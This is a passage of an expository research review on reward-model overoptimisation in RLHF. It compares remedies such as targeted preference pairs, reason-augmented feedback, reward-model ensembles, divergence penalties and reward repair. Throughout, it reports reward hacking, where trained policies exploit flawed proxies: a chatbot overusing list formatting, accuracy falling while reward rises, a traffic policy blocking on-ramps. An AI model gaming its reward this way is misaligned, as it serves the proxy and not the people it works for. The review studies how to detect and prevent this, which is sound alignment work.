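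Some developers already update their proxies during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts a rubric to the model's current answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the more common practice of collecting new preferences on the latest answers and retraining the reward model. Over four rounds, overoptimisation decreased and the true reward rose, most when they kept the preferences from every earlier round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

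In this experiment, a large reward model supplied both the preferences and the true reward, so the new labels always reflected everything the true reward measured. The experiment therefore tests whether new labels can correct errors that the judge can detect. If human judges cannot tell that an answer is false, asking them about newer answers will not make the proxy reward truthfulness.

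## Finding and reducing wrong tradeoffs

More labels correct a wrong tradeoff only if they concern answers that plausible objectives rank differently.

### Collecting comparisons that reveal the tradeoff

Suppose truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.9 and people always pick the answer with the higher true score. Of 15,000 random pairs, about 2,150 are conflict pairs, in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Labels on the other 12,850 give no information about the tradeoff. A developer who finds the conflict pairs first and asks people only about those can learn as much about the tradeoff with 86% fewer labels, but finding them requires rating all 30,000 answers on both signals. A language model can do that cheaply, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, provided the developer already knows which signals to separate.

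The saving is much smaller if people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With standardised signals and true weights of ¼ and ¾, about 10,000 conflict pairs then give as precise an estimate of the ratio of the weights as 15,000 random pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, the two answers in a conflict pair typically differ on each signal by only about a third as much as in a random pair, so many of the choices are close to coin flips. Conflict pairs also provide little information about how much overall quality matters, which affects the ratio too. If the signals had the same spread but were uncorrelated, about 1,700 pairs would give the same precision. Pairs with large differences in every direction are therefore more useful than conflict pairs alone.

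Ordinary sampling rarely produces such pairs, so someone has to construct them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for this targeted intervention over passively collecting users' prompts and choices. Their multihead and adversarial reward models helped little when the data contained no exceptions to the correlation. In CoinRun, a few randomised levels were enough to change what the agents learned.

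*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method for varying one signal at a time. A language model rewrites an answer to change mainly one quality that should matter, and the better version is labeled as preferred. For qualities that should not matter, the method takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. One answer may use bullet points, but neither answers the new question, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points by themselves.

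Pairs of answers that differ in only one signal, such as truthfulness, can show whether that signal should count. If people label these pairs consistently, the labels don't show how much it should count, because any positive weight on truthfulness favors the more truthful answer. To learn the tradeoff, the developer has to compare answers in which two signals move in opposite directions, such as a summary with factual errors that fits the requested length and a corrected version that exceeds it.

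### Asking people for their reasons

A person's reason for preferring one answer can show how they weigh its qualities, even when the choice alone doesn't. Suppose someone prefers an answer that scores two points higher on truthfulness and one point higher on instruction-following. Any positive weights on the two qualities would explain that choice. If the person adds that instruction-following decided it, then one point of instruction-following counted for more than two points of truthfulness, which rules out the swapped weights.

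*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding reasons to preference feedback helps, using simulated robot arms. Each comparison showed an arm handling the larger or the smaller of two cubes, and the label always favoured the larger. In the picking task the larger cube was always red, so colour predicted the label as well as size did. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours.

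ReCouPLe converts the reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the reward model's internal space using a frozen language model. It then splits the description of each arm's behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part predict the choice while keeping the reward from the remainder equal for both options.

The researchers trained this model on both the picking task and a placing task in which the larger cube was blue. It ranked 82% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, compared with 60% for joint training without reasons. When only a quarter of the training pairs came with a reason, accuracy was still 78%. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91%. The other methods hardly improved, as expected if the extra comparisons all had the same ambiguity.

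A program supplied these reasons, and they were always correct. People's reasons will be less reliable, especially for the biases a developer most wants to find. For example, someone swayed by an answer's length is unlikely to write that down. Reasons also take longer to give than choices, so the result with a quarter of the pairs is the most useful in practice.

### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct existing reward models without new human labels. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs, with the original winner still labelled as better. They used between 500 and 1,000 altered pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples to keep the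 training data from becoming too unusual.

The table shows how often the reward models preferred the answer with more of each feature. The last column gives the change in how often they disagreed with the human majority, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Feature | Models before | Models after | People | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | much less than 61% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
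| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | below 50% | 7.9 points lower | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 89.5% | 79.5% | about 90% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Jargon and vagueness account for nearly all of the improvement, and only their intervals exclude zero. For length, the models chose the longer answer much less often but agreed with people barely more often. They had evidently learned to penalise length without learning which long answers people dislike.

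The design of the altered pairs explains why the method can overcorrect. The losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o added the feature, so these are not conflict pairs, and a penalty of any size on the feature fits them. The models had favoured structure and flattery no more than people did, so the added penalty overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure human preferences on controlled pairs first and retrain only where the model differs from them.

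Retraining on single features barely changed average RewardBench scores, and retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by about 0.9%. This suggests that general ability was largely preserved, but RewardBench was not sensitive enough to reveal the original biases.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes a way to correct a reward model without changing its weights. The method compares the sparse-autoencoder features active in original and altered texts, identifies those whose activation the alterations increase most, and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. The paper reports substantially fewer wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination. Because the method needs examples of the alterations, it offers no obvious protection against biases that nobody has thought to test for.

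### Testing where objectives disagree

Average accuracy on random pairs is a poor test of the tradeoff, so a developer should report accuracy on conflict pairs separately. Estimating that accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 conflict pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, a random test set would need about 17,000 pairs to contain that many.

Even the separate figure can hide a wrong tradeoff. The true objective and the swapped-weights proxy choose the same answer when gaining a point of instruction-following means losing more than three points of truthfulness or less than a third of one, so a test full of such lopsided conflicts would not distinguish them. Sorting the results by the ratio of truthfulness lost to instruction-following gained shows where the reward model's preference switches from one answer to the other, and therefore what tradeoff it has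 learned.

Developers can also check whether the signals correlate differently in the optimised chatbot's answers than in the training comparisons. If the correlation was 0.6 in training and is −0.8 among the new answers, the trace formula implies that imprecise weights cause 2.3 times as much squared error on the new answers as on the original ones. This check requires only measurements of the signals, not new preference labels, so developers can repeat it throughout training.

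A change in how often a feature appears can be just as revealing. In the helpfulness data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training against their reward models, the share rose to roughly 50% in several runs. Summaries became about twice as long on a task that rewarded the ones people prefer, and shorter on a task that rewarded factual consistency. This drift isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like the lists, but it shows that the chatbot now writes kinds of answers that the comparisons barely covered. The researchers found these patterns by inspecting outputs and then wrote programs to count them, so the counts cover only features that someone had noticed.

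### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by averaging. If one model overrates an answer by chance, the others may not. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five for selecting summaries by best-of-n sampling. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the original chatbot's summaries 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining, and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a language model without access to those preferences also rated the ensembles higher than single models.

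Averaging removes only the errors that the members do not share. If J models have errors of equal variance and average correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

models with unrelated errors. As J grows, this approaches 1/r and then stops. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

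Reward models trained on the same correlated data can share the same error. In the earlier example, least squares gave length a weight of 0.44 because half the variance in the measurement of instruction-following was noise. Five models with equally noisy measurements would each give length a weight of about 0.44, and so would their average. Different random seeds would change the small sampling errors around that figure, and averaging would shrink those errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimisation carry over to the true reward when the proxy is close to it on the original model's answers. Averaging can bring the proxy closer by reducing the sampling errors, but it leaves the shared error in place.

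Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement between judge models can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and every judge were right. Telling these cases apart requires accurate outside evidence, such as a human check or a program that verifies the answer. In one test, they estimated that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, but they measured the judges' errors against another model's verdicts. Any independent noise in those verdicts looks like an error shared by all four judges, so the true figure may be higher.

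More cautious ways of combining scores have not clearly helped. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when using each answer's lowest score and 7.5% when using the best single judge. No rule clearly beat averaging, but the test was weak because the small model writing the answers got only 3% of its attempts right. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that averaging usually did about as well as any other method.

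An ensemble's advantage over a single evaluator can disappear during long training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems with rewards from several evaluators instead of one. The reward rose more smoothly, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell, just as with a single evaluator. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, list formatting became more common under the ensemble as well as under its individual members.

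### Choosing by the worst plausible weights

A developer who doesn't know the weights can also judge each answer by its lowest score under any plausible weights. Suppose the weight on truthfulness is between ¼ and ¾, with the rest on instruction-following. Answer C from the first table scores at least 2.75 and answer D at least 3.25, so this rule picks D. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea while a chatbot is writing. Its method estimates how well each possible continuation will do on each objective, finds the worst-case weights, and favours continuations that do well under them. The paper reports that this method achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods it was compared with.

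The rule loses some value when a better guess was available. On McClelland's quarter-circle frontier, it gives the balanced option, as equal weights do. If the true weights are ¼ and ¾, that option loses 11% of the attainable value, whereas swapped weights lose 40% and correct weights lose nothing. The rule is most useful when the range of plausible weights is wide and a bad tradeoff would lose a lot of value.

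The result of optimizing for the worst case also depends on the scale of each objective. If every answer gets a low score for truthfulness because the raters were strict, truthfulness will dominate the worst case. Choosing comparable scales requires some of the same judgement about tradeoffs that the developer could not make. Changing the weights also cannot make up for a signal that is missing from the list of objectives.

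### Staying close to a reference policy

All the remedies so far try to improve the scores. A developer can also limit how far optimisation moves the model from behaviour for which the scores were reasonable. The standard method in chatbot training is to subtract a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for how far the model's action probabilities differ from those of a reference policy, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training.

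Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate χ², we divide how often each action in each situation occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the reference policy, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour and subtract 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so behaviour that has become 1,000 times more common contributes about 7 to the average under KL but 999 under χ².

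They prove a lower bound on the true reward. If c is the correlation between proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c.

We apply the bound to best-of-n sampling in the running example. At ρ = 0.6, the swapped-weights proxy has c = 0.88. For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. For the last column, we assume that the signals are normally distributed.

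| Answers sampled (n) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 15 | 0.26 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 49 | none | 2.21 |

The guaranteed gain disappears while the actual gain is still growing, because the guarantee has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation, including those that fall sharply on the answers selection favours. A developer who stopped where the guarantee was highest would give up a lot of improvement in this benign case, but would be protected in cases that look the same beforehand.

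Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the five settings described earlier. The table gives the true reward for four of them.

| Setting | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic control | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
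| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapses that followed training on the proxy alone, except that the KL penalty still allowed a slight loss in the insulin simulation. The two penalties differed most in that simulation. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, so a penalty on actions prevents the damage only when it is so strong that it also prevents improvement. A penalty on situations responds directly to the unusual glucose levels.

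In epidemic control, the better penalty achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, because the best policy was very unlike the reference. Keeping a policy close to the reference rules out unfamiliar good behaviour as well as unfamiliar bad behaviour. The table also somewhat overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, since the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer could not observe the true reward directly.

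For a chatbot that gives a single reply to each prompt, no later situations depend on the reply, so penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, and only the choice of divergence matters. The true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, up from 16.37 before training. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. But estimating occupancy is harder than comparing action probabilities, and requires training an extra network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

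None of these penalties changes the proxy's weights. A chatbot trained with the swapped-weights proxy still gives up too much instruction-following for truthfulness, but over a range of answers in which the two signals remain more closely correlated.

### Repairing the reward where it fails

Optimisation can also help to find the comparisons that a developer needs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that somebody wrote by hand and correct it in rounds:

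1. They train a policy on the current reward.
2. They collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, and obtain preferences between them.
3. They fit a correction to add to the original reward, then train again.

If the policy has learned to block the on-ramps, people compare a run that has a very high proxy reward with an ordinary run, and they prefer the ordinary one. Their preferences contradict the proxy where it does the most harm, and nobody has to list the signals in advance.

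The fitting procedure discourages unnecessary changes. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps the correction near zero on both runs. When it ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty applies only to the preferred run, so the procedure tends to lower the reward of the other run instead of raising that of the preferred one. This suits rewards that are too high for some kinds of behaviour, as many hacked rewards are. The penalties fade over the rounds in case the original reward has a different flaw.

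Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the same traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato simulations. Within their labelling budgets, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch and using the original proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The repaired rewards also produced better policies than the reference policies in all four simulations. The reference policies were often too weak for the penalty to work well, but even a randomly initialised policy provided a useful contrast for repairing the reward.

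The preferences came from the simulations' true rewards, with some random noise, but a human comparing two long insulin records might miss what went wrong. The comparisons are between rather extreme and ordinary behaviour, which is enough to reject a disastrous policy but may not settle finer tradeoffs. In the insulin simulation, training longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true reward again, so the developer would have had to keep collecting comparisons as optimisation continued.
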